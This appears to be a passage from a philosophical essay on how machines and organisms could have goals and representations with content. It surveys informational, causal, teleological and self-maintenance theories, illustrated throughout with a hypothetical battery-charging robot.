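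Later theorists, among them the philosopher Ernest Nagel, defined goals by a pattern of behaviour instead of by signals. On their view, a system has a goal if it can reach some outcome from different starting points and compensate for disturbances. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl does both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when someone pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring several independent variables, but Bedau describes a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, and it has those too. On this view, a faulty system would also have as its goal whatever wrong state it keeps returning to.

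Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an older example from Israel Scheffler, a cat that crouches at an empty mousehole. Saying that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared does not identify its goal, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, which it was not waiting for. And it would not have chased the mouse if its owner had produced some salmon at the critical moment. Adding "unless something gets in the way" makes the analysis true of anything. For a robot, one could appeal to what the designer intended, but Tugby points out that this explains one purposive notion by another. The feedback account is still a good explanation of how machines steer, but it gives no standard by which a machine that steers well can have gone to the wrong place.

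### Information that cannot be false

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) started from what a signal tells its receiver. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F only if

P(s is F | r) = 1,

given what the receiver already knows, where that knowledge alone would leave the probability below 1. He had a reason for such a strict figure, which is that information should survive being passed on. Suppose 0.95 were enough. A reading might then carry the information that a lamp is on, and the lamp's being on might carry the information that a charger is live. But if the two links fail independently, the reading makes it only about 90% probable that the charger is live, and the information has leaked away.

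Suppose a window near the hutch sometimes reflects the lamp. Over a month the charging robot stores 100 bearings, 96 from the lamp and four from the window. Given a stored bearing, the probability that the charger lies in that direction is 0.96. The condition requires a probability of 1, so none of the bearings, including the 96 correct ones, carries the information that the charger is there. If someone hangs a curtain over the window, the probability rises to 1 and every bearing carries the information, but every bearing is then also correct, so under this condition a bearing can never carry the information and be wrong.

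The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same limit in the kind of meaning that smoke has. If smoke means fire, there must be a fire. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has its meaning even if it is false, and the same is true of thoughts.

All 100 bearings do indicate with certainty that the lamp *or its reflection* lies in that direction. If this is their content, the four bearings from the window were true as well. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because taking the content to be "A or B" can turn any apparent error into a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1984 paper by Fodor and illustrates it with a mental symbol caused by dogs and also by foxes in poor light. A causal theory has to explain why the symbol means *dog*, so that the fox produces a mistake, when *dog or fox* fits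 the causes better.

Lowering the required probability does not help. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, notes that in the weaker sense of information, one state carries information about another whenever it changes the other's probability. Such information is so common that a stored bearing raises the probability not only of a charger in that direction, but also of a lamp, a wall socket and light on the photocell. Choosing the strongest correlate as the content gives the wrong answer, because it is usually something close to the sensor. An animal's alarm state may correlate tightly with a pattern of shadow on its retina and only loosely with predators, yet predators are the more plausible content.

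Another repair is to consider only *normal conditions*, as when one says that twelve rings mean a tree was twelve years old provided the weather was normal. In normal conditions no reflections reach the robot. But light still strikes its photocell before the bearing enters its memory, so this does not establish whether the stored bearing represents the lamp or the light. Normal conditions must also be defined, and defining them as "conditions in which the robot gets it right" would assume what the theory has to explain.

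Dretske suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things produce it, and that it can be false afterwards. Fodor replied that a fox seen in poor light during the lessons would have produced the same state, so the pupil had learned to respond to *dog or fox*, even though the teacher had kept foxes away.

### Errors that depend on successes

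Fodor's own solution, which he developed in the late 1980s, starts from the idea that errors depend on correct uses. A symbol means *cow* if cows reliably cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because cows do. The dependence must be *asymmetric*, so cows would still cause the symbol even if the other things did not. For example, horses on a dark night cause people to think "cow" because they look like cows. If cows stopped causing the thought, such horses would stop too, but people could learn to tell horses from cows and still recognise cows.

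The window passes the test. If a filter stops the photocell from responding to the lamp's colour, it also stops responding to the reflection. If a hood blocks light from the window, the photocell still responds to the lamp. The bearing is therefore about the lamp, and bearings caused by the window are errors. But the desk lamp does not pass if it has the same colour and brightness as the lamp in the hutch. Any change to the photocell that breaks one connection breaks the other, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other. On Fodor's theory, then, the robot's state is about light of that kind, and its trip to the wrong lamp involved no false representation.

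This may be the right verdict for so crude a sensor, and a sceptic about the tortoise would say the same. Shea objects more generally that Fodor never explained where the asymmetry comes from. Mistaken uses of "cow" may well depend on correct ones because the word means *cow*, in which case the theory has the order of explanation backwards.

### What a state is for

Teleological theories derive the standard of correctness from history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive, so pumping is a heart's function, even when the heart fails to pump. If a state's content comes from this kind of function, the state can be false much as a heart can fail to pump.

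In the best-known version, which Ruth Millikan published in 1984, a state's content depends on the part of the system that uses the state, which philosophers call its *consumer*. For the charging robot, this is the steering routine. Engineers keep making robots with this routine because it gets the robots charged. Following the stored number could lead to a charge in the usual way only if there was a charger in the stored direction. The state's content is therefore that there is a charger in that direction, so the desk lamp produced a false state. The state has this content even when the charger is missing, because the content depends on chargers that earlier robots found. Shea gives the dances of honeybees as the classic biological case. A dance leads other bees to a location, and the practice has persisted because they find nectar there.

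Karen Neander instead based content on what the *sensory* part of a system has the function of responding to. A toad's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, so its states are roughly about those things, even if natural selection favoured the response because they are usually food. Similarly, the robot's state is about a bright light in a certain direction. Millikan and Neander agree that functions fix content but disagree about the desk lamp. On Millikan's theory the robot had false information, while on Neander's it had true information about a useless light.

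The disagreement is a form of what Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, calls content indeterminacy. Some philosophers try to solve this problem with more precise accounts of what selection favours, and others accept that the contents of simple states are indeterminate. Accepting indeterminacy seems reasonable for a robot with one photocell, although it means there is no fact about whether the robot was mistaken.

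Nicholas Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds requirements about how the system works inside. The system must have a *task function*, an outcome that it reaches across a range of inputs and conditions, and that evolution, learning or a contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised. Its internal states must also be related to the world in a way it can exploit, by correlation or by *structural correspondence*, in which relations among the states mirror relations among things outside. In the charging robot, numbers that differ by 90 correspond to directions a quarter-turn apart. Finally, the system must reach the outcome by an internal procedure that uses these relations. As Bernache points out, one can find a correspondence between almost any two sets of things, so which one counts depends mostly on the task function.

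### Why the state steers

The functions in these theories depend on the past, but the turn happens now, so what does the content contribute to it? Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* starts a process. A *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that this trigger has that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but pressing the button rings a bell instead of opening a gate because an electrician connected the button to the bell.

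In the charging robot, the low battery and the number 40 in the memory cell trigger a 40-degree turn. Dretske conceded that meaning has no part in this. He claimed that it can help to explain why the number is connected to the steering in the first place, provided that the system learned the connection. Patrick Butlin, in a paper on machine learning in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), sets out his conditions:

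1. Internal states of type R correlate with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce behaviour B when it is in a state of type R.
3. It learns this partly because states of type R correlate with E.

Dretske's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking in that state brings palatable food, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. The state indicated pellets before the bird learned anything, but Dretske counts it as a representation, which can be false, only once the bird uses it as an indicator.

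A version of the charging robot could learn in the same way. Suppose each number initially produces a random turn, and a learning rule strengthens the connections the robot has just used whenever it reaches a charger. After a few hundred trips, the number 40 produces a turn of 40 degrees to the left. Now suppose an experimenter repeats the training with the same sequence of numbers but moves the charger to a random place after each bearing. The numbers no longer carry information about the charger's location, so the rewards come haphazardly and no useful connection forms. The vehicles are the same in both trainings, but their relation to the world differs, and the robot ends up steering differently. Critics of content asked for a test of this kind, and the relation to the world passes it when the test covers the robot's history rather than a single run of its program.

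However, this result explains why the robot is disposed to turn left at 40, but not why the motor started a moment ago. It also concerns past correlations, so whether today's bearing is true still makes no difference to the turn.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning when evolution or a designer could set it up just as well. According to Butlin, a simple answer is that otherwise a thermostat would count as governed by thought, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. That argument is weak because it assumes its conclusion. There is a better argument for machines. When an engineer connects the memory cell to the steering, the correlation with chargers affects the wiring only because the engineer knows about it. The explanation then depends on the engineer's beliefs, which a theory that derives meaning from causes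 would still have to explain.

### Designed, trained, copied and accidental robots

Artefacts are difficult for theories that explain function by selection alone. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* mentions a newly invented gadget, which has no evolutionary history but may clearly have a function. The obvious source of that function is the designer's intentions, and this need not be circular if evolution and learning can first explain those intentions. But the meaning of the robot's states would then derive from people. Designers' intentions are also an unreliable guide to what a machine does. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 remark that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes.

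Functions that a machine acquires by learning depend less on the designer, although the designer still chooses the learning rule and the reward. Butlin argues that these functions come in different grades. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, its training procedure compared its output with the correct label and adjusted its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Some pattern of activity came to correlate with pandas, and partly because of that correlation, it came to produce the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency. Butlin thinks this shows that the conditions are too weak, since AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but pursues no goal.

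What AlexNet lacks, on his account, is training that takes into account how its outputs change its later inputs. Reinforcement learning does so. In the variety called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves this estimate towards the reward R plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The error that drives the change is

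R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount for rewards that come later.

Suppose the robot starts with value estimates of zero, a discount of 0.9 and a rule that corrects half of each error. Turning to the lamp earns nothing, and driving forward from there earns 10 points when the robot docks. On the first trip, the turn produces no error, so its value stays at 0, while the value of driving forward rises to 5. On the second trip, the turn leads to a state where driving forward is now worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of turning rises to 2.25, even though turning itself earns no points. The robot comes to turn *because* turning leads to charging, and Butlin holds that this is what gives a whole system a goal, as opposed to giving its parts functions.

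Butlin accepts the odd consequence that two robots could behave alike though only one is an agent. Someone could train a second robot, by AlexNet's method, to copy every output of the first. The second would not be an agent, because it learned to match examples rather than to get charged. The large language models Butlin discusses fail his test for the same reason if they were trained only to predict the next word, since their outputs did not affect their inputs during that training. A model that learned from rewards over long sequences of its own actions could pass.

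A robot whose training has ended still has a goal on this view, because its learning still explains what it does. But engineers usually train one robot and copy its weights to the rest. Copying fits Millikan's theory well, since her functions belong to things that people or organisms reproduce because of what earlier ones did. Dretske's conditions require that the system itself learned, so a copy meets them only if the whole fleet counts as a single learner. Butlin does not discuss copies and limits his claims to particular implementations, but his point about robots that have stopped learning seems to extend to copies.

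The hardest case for all these theories is a robot that gets its weights by accident. Suppose a memory fault scrambles a new robot's weights and, by chance, leaves it with exactly those of a trained robot. It will find its charger as well as the trained robot does.

| How the robot got its weights | Does its state have a function, for Millikan? | Does content help to explain its steering, for Dretske? | Does it have a goal, for Butlin? |
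|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer wrote them | yes, from the designer's purposes | no | no |
| It learned from reward | yes | yes | yes |
| It learned to match another robot's outputs | yes | yes | no |
| An engineer copied them from a robot that learned from reward | yes | doubtful | apparently yes |
| A memory fault produced them | no | no | no |

The last row corresponds to a thought experiment about "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges by chance from a swamp. Millikan and Butlin both accept that he would have no history to ground his functions or his agency, at least at first. Many people find this absurd, and engineers may object even more strongly, since they could not tell by examining the accidental robot that its bearings were about nothing. Nagel's approach implies the opposite, because whether a system has a goal depends on how it is organised now. An account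 like Barandiaran and Rama's in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, which takes the standard from a system's self-maintenance, might imply the same as Nagel's.

Defenders of the historical account can reply that the accidental robot differs in a way that matters for explanation. A trained robot's past explains why its turns fit the positions of chargers so well. In the accidental robot the fit is luck, and citing information about chargers would hide that. This reply is fair about the origin of the fit, but it is less convincing once the robot is running, because a technician can predict equally well where either robot will go next.

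These theories may also apply to too many machines. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, argues that Fodor's and Dretske's criteria apply to artefacts to which nobody is justified in attributing a mind. That counts against them as theories of what it takes to have a mind, but not necessarily as theories of meaning, since a robot's memory cell might be about a charger even if the robot has no mind.

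### If use comes before content

Bernache presses a difficulty that applies even if a teleological theory assigns every content correctly. He distinguishes *input theories*, such as Fodor's and Dretske's of 1981, which fix content by what causes a state, from *output theories*, such as Millikan's and Shea's, which fix it by what the state does. His argument against output theories runs roughly as follows:

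1. On an output theory, a state has its content because of the causal role it plays in the system.
2. If a state has its content because of its causal role, the content cannot help to explain why it has that role.
3. Therefore the content does not explain the state's causal role and is only a by-product of it.

The robot's memory cell is about the charger because the steering uses the cell to reach chargers. So the fact that the cell is about the charger cannot explain why the steering uses it.

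The best reply is that "causal role" covers different events at different times. In his account of how selection gives rise to functions, Butlin notes that we explain why a trait exists by citing the effects of *earlier* instances of it. Similarly, a footpath across a field can exist because people walked there in the past and also explain why people walk there today, without circularity. The cell became a store of charger directions because earlier bearings led robots to chargers, so today's bearing can have its content before today's trip begins.

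This removes the circle but does not by itself show that content has any effect. The robot's history affects today's turn only through the weights it left behind, much as a footpath's history affects walkers through the flattened grass. The accidental robot has the same weights, so the reply still needs a present effect that depends on content.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski proposed success as one in 2017. Bernache sets out their argument, which uses interventions. When the charger is 40 degrees to the left and the cell holds 40, the robot succeeds. If the cell is changed to 60, the robot turns too far and misses. If the charger is then moved to 60 degrees as well, the robot succeeds again, although it moves differently than it did at first. If the cell is then put back to 40, the robot fails. The number alone determines how the robot moves, but its success depends on whether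 the number matches the charger's position.

Bernache answers that the same is true of components that represent nothing. Small wheels suit a smooth floor and large ones a thick carpet. A robot with the wrong wheels gets stuck, and it moves again if the floor is changed to suit them, but nobody thinks that wheels represent floors. A representation, unlike a wheel, is *supposed* to match something, but Bernache doubts that being supposed to match has any effect of its own.

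He is probably right about that, but the wheel example proves less than he needs. It shows that a match can affect success without there being any content, but where there is content, the match could still affect success. If a true bearing is one that matches the charger's position, then whether the bearing is true affects whether the robot gets charged, which is a good part of what people want to know when they ask whether a robot had the right information.

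Dretske's later theory is partly immune to the argument, because the correlation between bearings and chargers exists before the robot learns to use it and helps to explain why it does. But this correlation is information of the kind that cannot be false. The robot's state can be in error only after learning has given it a function, so what explains the wiring is not yet content in the full sense. Robert Cummins and his collaborators argued in 2006 that full content must exist before use, since learning involves treating a network's early responses as errors and so must depend on what the network's inputs mean. Bernache does not think this follows, and the example of the charging robot supports him, because a trip that ends without a charge is a failure by the standard of the reward whether or not any of the robot's states mean anything yet.

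### The kind of reduction on offer

Rosenblueth and colleagues came closest to offering a *translation*. They restricted "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, so anyone who accepts their usage can substitute one phrase for the other. But this restriction changes the word's meaning and doesn't cover the cases of the missing charger and the trip to the wrong lamp. Dretske's 1981 condition would give an *identity* between carrying information and a relation of probability, but only for information that is always true.

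Fodor claimed only that asymmetric dependence is sufficient for content, not that all content consists in it. If he was right, we could derive some facts about meaning from facts about causal laws. But we could not infer asymmetric dependence from the fact that a system has content, so his claim would not explain what meaning is in every system that has it.

Teleological theories are also meant to establish identities, and Millikan did not expect anyone to find her account of functions by reflecting on the word "function". Shea is more cautious. He requires that content supervene on the physical and connect in illuminating ways with non-semantic facts, but he treats reduction as only one way to meet these requirements. He also expects that what makes a state mean something may differ between kinds of system. If so, there might be one identity for robots that learn from reward and another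 for bees, and no single bridge law for a generalisation that covers both.

None of these theories supports *replacement*, although Bernache's argument suggests it, since an explanation of how a robot moves could leave out a mere by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no causal theory has won general agreement, and that attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes repeatedly risk reintroducing semantic notions. Even a teleological theory that avoided this would not reduce semantic explanations to an engineer's causal-formal explanations of a particular turn. The engineer cites the charge, the number in the cell and the steering code, whereas the theory identifies the number's content with a pattern that includes trips the robot made months ago, or that a different robot made before somebody copied its weights.

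## Accounting for meaning by what keeps a system in existence

An accidental robot and a trained one with the same weights will each keep running if it finds a live charger and stop if it doesn't. Some theorists therefore base the standard of correctness on what a system needs now to persist, not on its history. On this proposal, information means something to a system if the system would not last as well without it.

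Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, expressed the proposal mathematically. Their definition is meant to apply to any physical system, including rocks and hurricanes. They avoided using an observer's goals, because the information would then have meaning for the observer and not for the system. They also avoided teleological functions, which come from a history of selection that a newly designed organism does not have.

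### Scrambling the match with the surroundings

The theory starts from correlation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call correlation between two things *syntactic information*, using "syntactic" for statistics that ignore meaning and not for the shapes of symbols. If X is the state of the system at the start and Y the state of its environment, their mutual information in bits is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

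It is zero when knowing one state tells us nothing about the other.

A hypothetical robot spends each night in a hall with four chargers, to the north, east, south and west. A switch picks one at random to be live, each with equal probability. The robot's sensor stores the direction of the live charger, and its battery has enough power for one trip. Because the stored direction is always correct, the mutual information between it and the live charger's direction is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

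Suppose next that there are thousands of these robots in thousands of halls, and someone intervenes by exchanging their memories at random. Each direction is still stored as often as before, and each robot still drives in the direction it has stored, but the memories no longer match the halls. In the formula, the product p(x)p(y) replaces p(x, y). Kolchinsky and Wolpert then let the original and the scrambled version run until a chosen time and compare how well the systems have persisted.

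They measure persistence with a *viability function*, V. For the robot, let V be the probability that it is still running the next morning. With its own memory the probability is 1, and with a random one it is 1/4. The *value of information* is the loss of viability:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Full scrambling shows that some information matters but not how much. A system might have one useful bit about where its food is and a thousand useless bits about other things. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, which groups some states of the environment together and scrambles the memories only within each group.

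| What the robot's memory still distinguishes | Information left | Chance of running next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1/4 |
| West from the other three | 0.81 bits | 1/2 |
| North or east from south or west | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| South, west, and "north or east" | 1.5 bits | 3/4 |
| All four directions | 2 bits | 1 |

The *amount of semantic information* is the smallest amount of information that can remain after scrambling without changing viability. Any scrambling lowers this robot's viability, so both bits are semantic. If the memory also recorded which of eight equally common colours the hall was painted, it would hold five bits, but scrambling the three about paint would not change viability. The theory also defines the *semantic content* of a state as the probabilities of different environments given that state, after scrambling has removed the correlations that don't affect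 viability. The content of a stored "north" is that the north charger is certainly live, and it includes nothing about the paint.

Rocks get almost no value from information, because moving them to other fields does not make them crumble sooner. A hurricane needs a flow of energy from a warm ocean, but it would persist just as well over a different one. Birds that have hidden food need information, because they could not find their stores in an unfamiliar forest and more of them would die.

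In a simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, an agent starts in the middle of five locations with exact information about which one contains food. Only about 1.37 of these 2.32 bits are semantic. The agent can eat anything within one step of it, so it does not matter which of the three middle locations has the food. A state that singles out the second location therefore has the content that food is in the second, third or fourth.

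This account faces a new form of the disjunction problem. Suppose the robot in the hall gets a battery that lasts for two trips, and a rule to try the opposite charger if the first is dead. It now needs only one bit, and according to the theory its stored "north" means "north or south". The robot therefore makes no error if its sensor stores "north" when the south charger is live. Defenders can reply that the difference no longer matters *to the robot*, but an engineer who tested the sensor would still call the reading wrong.

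Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and turns towards any resource its sensor detects. They measured viability as expected lifetime and scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor, running the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Noise barely affected the forager's lifetime up to a certain level, beyond which lifetimes fell sharply. The forager can do without an exact direction because it only has to pass near a resource to collect it. *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes extending the work to physical experiments, including one in a flow reactor.

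### What the theory leaves to choice

Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer an identity, in the sense used earlier, between semantic information and the correlation that a system causally needs to continue to exist. Their definition does not refer to a designer or to the system's past, so the accidental robot has semantic information as soon as its sensor stores a useful direction.

The amount of semantic information, however, depends on the time scale, the boundary between system and environment, and the starting probabilities, all of which the scientist chooses. After a minute, the robot in the hall is running whether its memory is right or wrong, so it has no semantic information. After a night it has two bits, and after a century it has none again, because it will have rusted either way. If the scientist counts the basement switch as part of the system, the live charger is no longer part of the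 environment that the system can have information about. If the starting probabilities make the north charger always live, there is no uncertainty for the memory to reduce, and the mutual information is zero.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices objective by picking the ones that give the most semantic information. They also suggest using this method to detect agents automatically. Everyone who did the calculation would get the same answer, but we would still need an argument that the boundary with the most information is the agent's true boundary.

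The choice of viability function is a bigger problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, which is high when a system is likely to be in one of only a few states. This suits organisms, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. But they admit that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself, and robots are a good example.

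The entropy here covers only where each robot in the halls ends up and whether it is charged. If all the robots reach live chargers, they are spread evenly over four places and the entropy is 2 bits. Scrambling leaves a random quarter of them charged, which raises the entropy to 2.81 bits, so the information is worth 0.81 bits. If a wiring fault instead sends every robot to the charger opposite the live one, they all go flat. But they do so predictably, and unlike a starved animal, a flat robot doesn't decay, so the entropy is again 2 bits. Scrambling raises it to 2.81 bits as before, so the information that ruins these robots is worth as much as the information that saved the others.

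The obvious remedy is to define viability as the chance of running, as in the table. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow such definitions, but then someone has to decide that running counts as survival and standing intact with a flat battery does not. They say that the scientist determines the viability function from outside, whereas Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a system usually has to exist in order to achieve any other goal, and that it may become possible to derive viability from the system's own dynamics. That is a good reason to prefer viability to an arbitrary goal, but for machines the observer still has to choose what counts as viability.

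The theory allows for misrepresentation, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify with information of negative value. With viability as the chance of running, the faulty wiring gives 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, so those robots would do better with random memories. But this value applies to a whole pattern of behaviour. The charging robot that drove to the desk lamp was usually right, and its information had positive value overall. The theory also gives a score to each single pairing of memory and environment, which is negative when the two rarely occur together. That score could mark an individual mistake, though it would measure how unusual the pairing was, not whether it did harm.

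Another difficulty is that the definition covers things that are not representations. Bernache's robots, for example, have wheels that suit their floors. If half of the robots work on smooth floors and half on carpet, swapping them between buildings will leave many stuck. Their wheels therefore carry a bit of semantic information about the floor. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately avoid the question of internal representations, so they can accept this result. But it suggests that they have defined useful fit in general, and representation is only one kind of useful fit.

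### Error that a system can detect

In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard offers a condition that wheels do not meet. He holds that mechanism is not enough for representation, because a representation can be wrong and a correspondence between two things contains no standard of right and wrong. A correspondence either exists or does not, but a theory of representation has to distinguish a correct representation, a false one and no representation at all.

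Bickhard looks for the standard in processes that keep themselves going. A rock lasts because it would take energy to break it. A candle flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen reach it, and it helps to supply both, by vaporising wax and by causing a draught that draws in air. But the flame cannot do anything different when conditions change. A bacterium can. It keeps swimming if it is moving towards more sugar and tumbles if it is moving towards less. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*, and derives content from it as follows:

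1. Something serves a function for a self-maintaining system if it helps to keep the system going.
2. An action does this only under certain conditions. Swimming on helps a bacterium only if there is more sugar ahead.
3. When the system selects an action, it presupposes that those conditions hold, and they may not.
4. What the system presupposes about its environment is the content of its representation.

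The resulting representation is of what will happen if the system acts in a certain way, not of what caused its present state. On this account, driving to the desk lamp clearly involved a false representation, because it presupposed that doing so would restore the charge. The twin robots, whose blue lamps mark chargers in one building and fire exits in the other, probably have representations with the same content, because going to the lamp gets both robots charged.

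Bickhard also requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, since otherwise it could not learn from them. The charging robot stopped at the desk lamp without registering that anything was wrong. An engineer could add a rule that deletes the stored direction if the charge has not risen a minute after arrival, and the robot would then use its failure to correct itself. Bickhard argues that theories like Millikan's and Dretske's do not meet this requirement, because no organism can check its present state against its evolutionary or learning history. He also argues that this history makes no difference to what a system does now, so functions that depend on it are epiphenomenal. His version of swampman is a lion that appears from nowhere, with a heart that pumps as well as any other lion's.

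One of Bickhard's own examples shows that a check of this kind is not enough by itself. Cummins described a toy car that steers through a maze by following a slot cut in a card. The slot matches the turns of the maze, but Bickhard points out that the card is correct only if the car is *supposed* to get through. If the aim were to hit a particular wall, a different card would be correct. Either aim would be the observer's, not the car's. One could say the same of the rule about the charge, since an engineer chose it. Bickhard's best answer is that a robot that never charges stops running, while hitting a wall leaves the toy car no worse off.

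Bickhard's account cites only flows of energy, sugar gradients and switches between two kinds of movement, so the idea that mechanism is not enough need not be a rejection of reduction. He rejects the view that basic particles have all the causal power and their organisation is only the setting in which they act. He thinks Kim's exclusion argument depends on this view, and replies that physics describes fields, which are processes and always organised, so if organisation had no effects, nothing would. A reductionist can accept all this, since nobody doubts that rearranging a robot's wires changes what it does.

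It is less clear whether the account yields a norm. Many philosophers hold that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. Bickhard replies that their argument assumes every new term must be an abbreviation for old ones, but the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" implicitly. He concedes that this reply only removes an obstacle. He still has to show why a flame that goes out has failed at something rather than merely ended.

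The content Bickhard assigns is also very broad. The robot's trip presupposes a charger ahead, wheels that grip, clean contacts and a working power supply. If the charge does not rise, the robot detects that some presupposition was false, but not which one. He accepts that such basic content is implicit, and hopes to build more specific representations from webs of linked expectations.

### Interpretation or causal explanation

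If meaning depends on self-maintenance, living things and their dealings with their surroundings are a natural place to look for it. In 2006, however, Stevan Harnad and Itiel Dror argued that cognition takes place inside the individual, and that the way to explain it is to build a robot that can do everything the organism can. Kravchenko replied in *Whence the autonomy?* (2007) that cognition is a function of living systems, and is distributed because those systems exist in "structural coupling" with an environment. He drew on the biologist Humberto Maturana's idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-production.

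Harnad answered that Kravchenko was offering interpretation, not causal explanation. A robot builder has a definite problem, to produce an organism's capacities, and can tell whether a robot has them. Harnad asked what problem autopoiesis was supposed to solve and what would count as solving it. He suspected that its supporters were trying to ease their discomfort about how mental states relate to bodily ones by spreading the mind over an ecosystem.

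The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Harnad also denies that computation is sufficient for cognition, because symbols need an outside interpreter unless the system can connect them to things through its own senses and movements. He grants that "in the brain" may be too narrow a location for cognition, since single-celled organisms have no brains, and that cognition may require biological materials. But he insists that a cognitive system ends at its sensory and motor surfaces, whatever it is made of.

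Harnad's complaint about the lack of a definite problem was fair in 2007, but it is harder to make against Kolchinsky and Wolpert. The number of bits a forager needs to survive is a definite quantity, and Sowinski and colleagues found a way to calculate it. However, this number does not explain how the forager gets or uses the bits. Explaining that still requires the kind of working model Harnad recommends.

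In *Aristotle, autonomy and the explanation of behaviour*, Herrera Pérez and Ziemke draw on a much older and wider idea of causal explanation. They recommend Aristotle's four causes to robot designers and compare them with autopoiesis and dynamical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains the four causes with a bronze statue. The material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, the efficient cause is the art of casting bronze, and the final cause is the finished statue, which is the purpose of the sculptor's work.

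Aristotle's formal cause is what it is to be a certain thing. He thought that in nature it often coincides with the final cause, so describing the form of an eye would involve saying what eyes are for. A program's rules are formal in a different sense, because one can follow them without knowing what anything is for or stands for. So an engineer who has written down all the charging robot's rules has not yet given its formal cause in Aristotle's sense.

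Explaining something by its final cause is not semantic explanation either. Aristotle argued that front teeth regularly grow sharp and back teeth broad because this is good for the animal, and that coincidence could not explain the regularity. His explanation does not attribute beliefs or desires to anything, and teeth do not represent food. Even if robots had ends in Aristotle's sense, we would still need to show that their states were about anything.

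### Animats that seem to have goals

Computer simulations can produce creatures that behave as if they had goals, and researchers can inspect every connection inside them. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses an experiment with "animats", simulated organisms controlled by small networks of logic gates. Blocks fell one at a time through a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, and an animat could move left or right below them. It gained fitness by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Each animat could have up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, which started with no connections. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations.

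Thirteen of the 50 produced animats that caught or avoided every block correctly. Six of the 13 had networks with feedback, and the rest did not. Albantakis compares one animat of each kind. In the one without feedback, signals pass only forwards from the sensors to the motors. In the one with feedback, two inner elements also affect each other.

The difference matters in *integrated information theory*, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Its quantity Φ is roughly the information lost by dividing the system at its weakest point. Φ is zero for any network that only feeds forwards, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. Albantakis concludes that such an animat is a series of switches that an observer has grouped together, not a causal unit of its own. The two elements with feedback do form a unit, though a very small one. On her view, neither animat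 has goals, and they appear to have them only because of something in us.

She also argues that finding information about blocks inside an animat would not settle the matter, because an observer has to decide which features of the world to look for, and a correlation with those features may not affect what the animat does. In a similar task, even animats with ten inner elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what was already in their sensors.

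The experiment shows that two networks with different internal organisation can do the same task perfectly. The claim that only an integrated network could have goals of its own comes from the theory, not the experiment. Millikan would judge the case differently, because selection favoured both networks for catching small blocks. Albantakis notes that a large enough feedforward network could perform any task. If so, no behaviour would require a system to have goals of its own, and citing such goals would not explain why an animat caught a block. She does find a practical role for integration, since a harder version of the task, which required more memory, led to more integrated networks.

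### Machines that others power and repair

Whether an artefact could have meaning of its own depends on how much of its upkeep it must do itself. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes the strict position that an autonomous system must produce its own parts through metabolism from more permissive positions that accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. A robot that relies on a factory for spare parts would not be autonomous under the strict position. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, on the grounds that their standards of success come from outside.

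Dependence on others cannot by itself disqualify a system. Infants depend on their parents, and Bickhard stresses that every self-maintaining process needs supplies from its surroundings. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) uses a better test, whether a system's operation depends on its own ability to maintain the conditions for that operation. A thermostat fails this test because it keeps working even if it fails to keep the room at the set temperature. The charging robot stops if it fails to charge, so it passes with respect to power, though not with respect to its motors or circuits.

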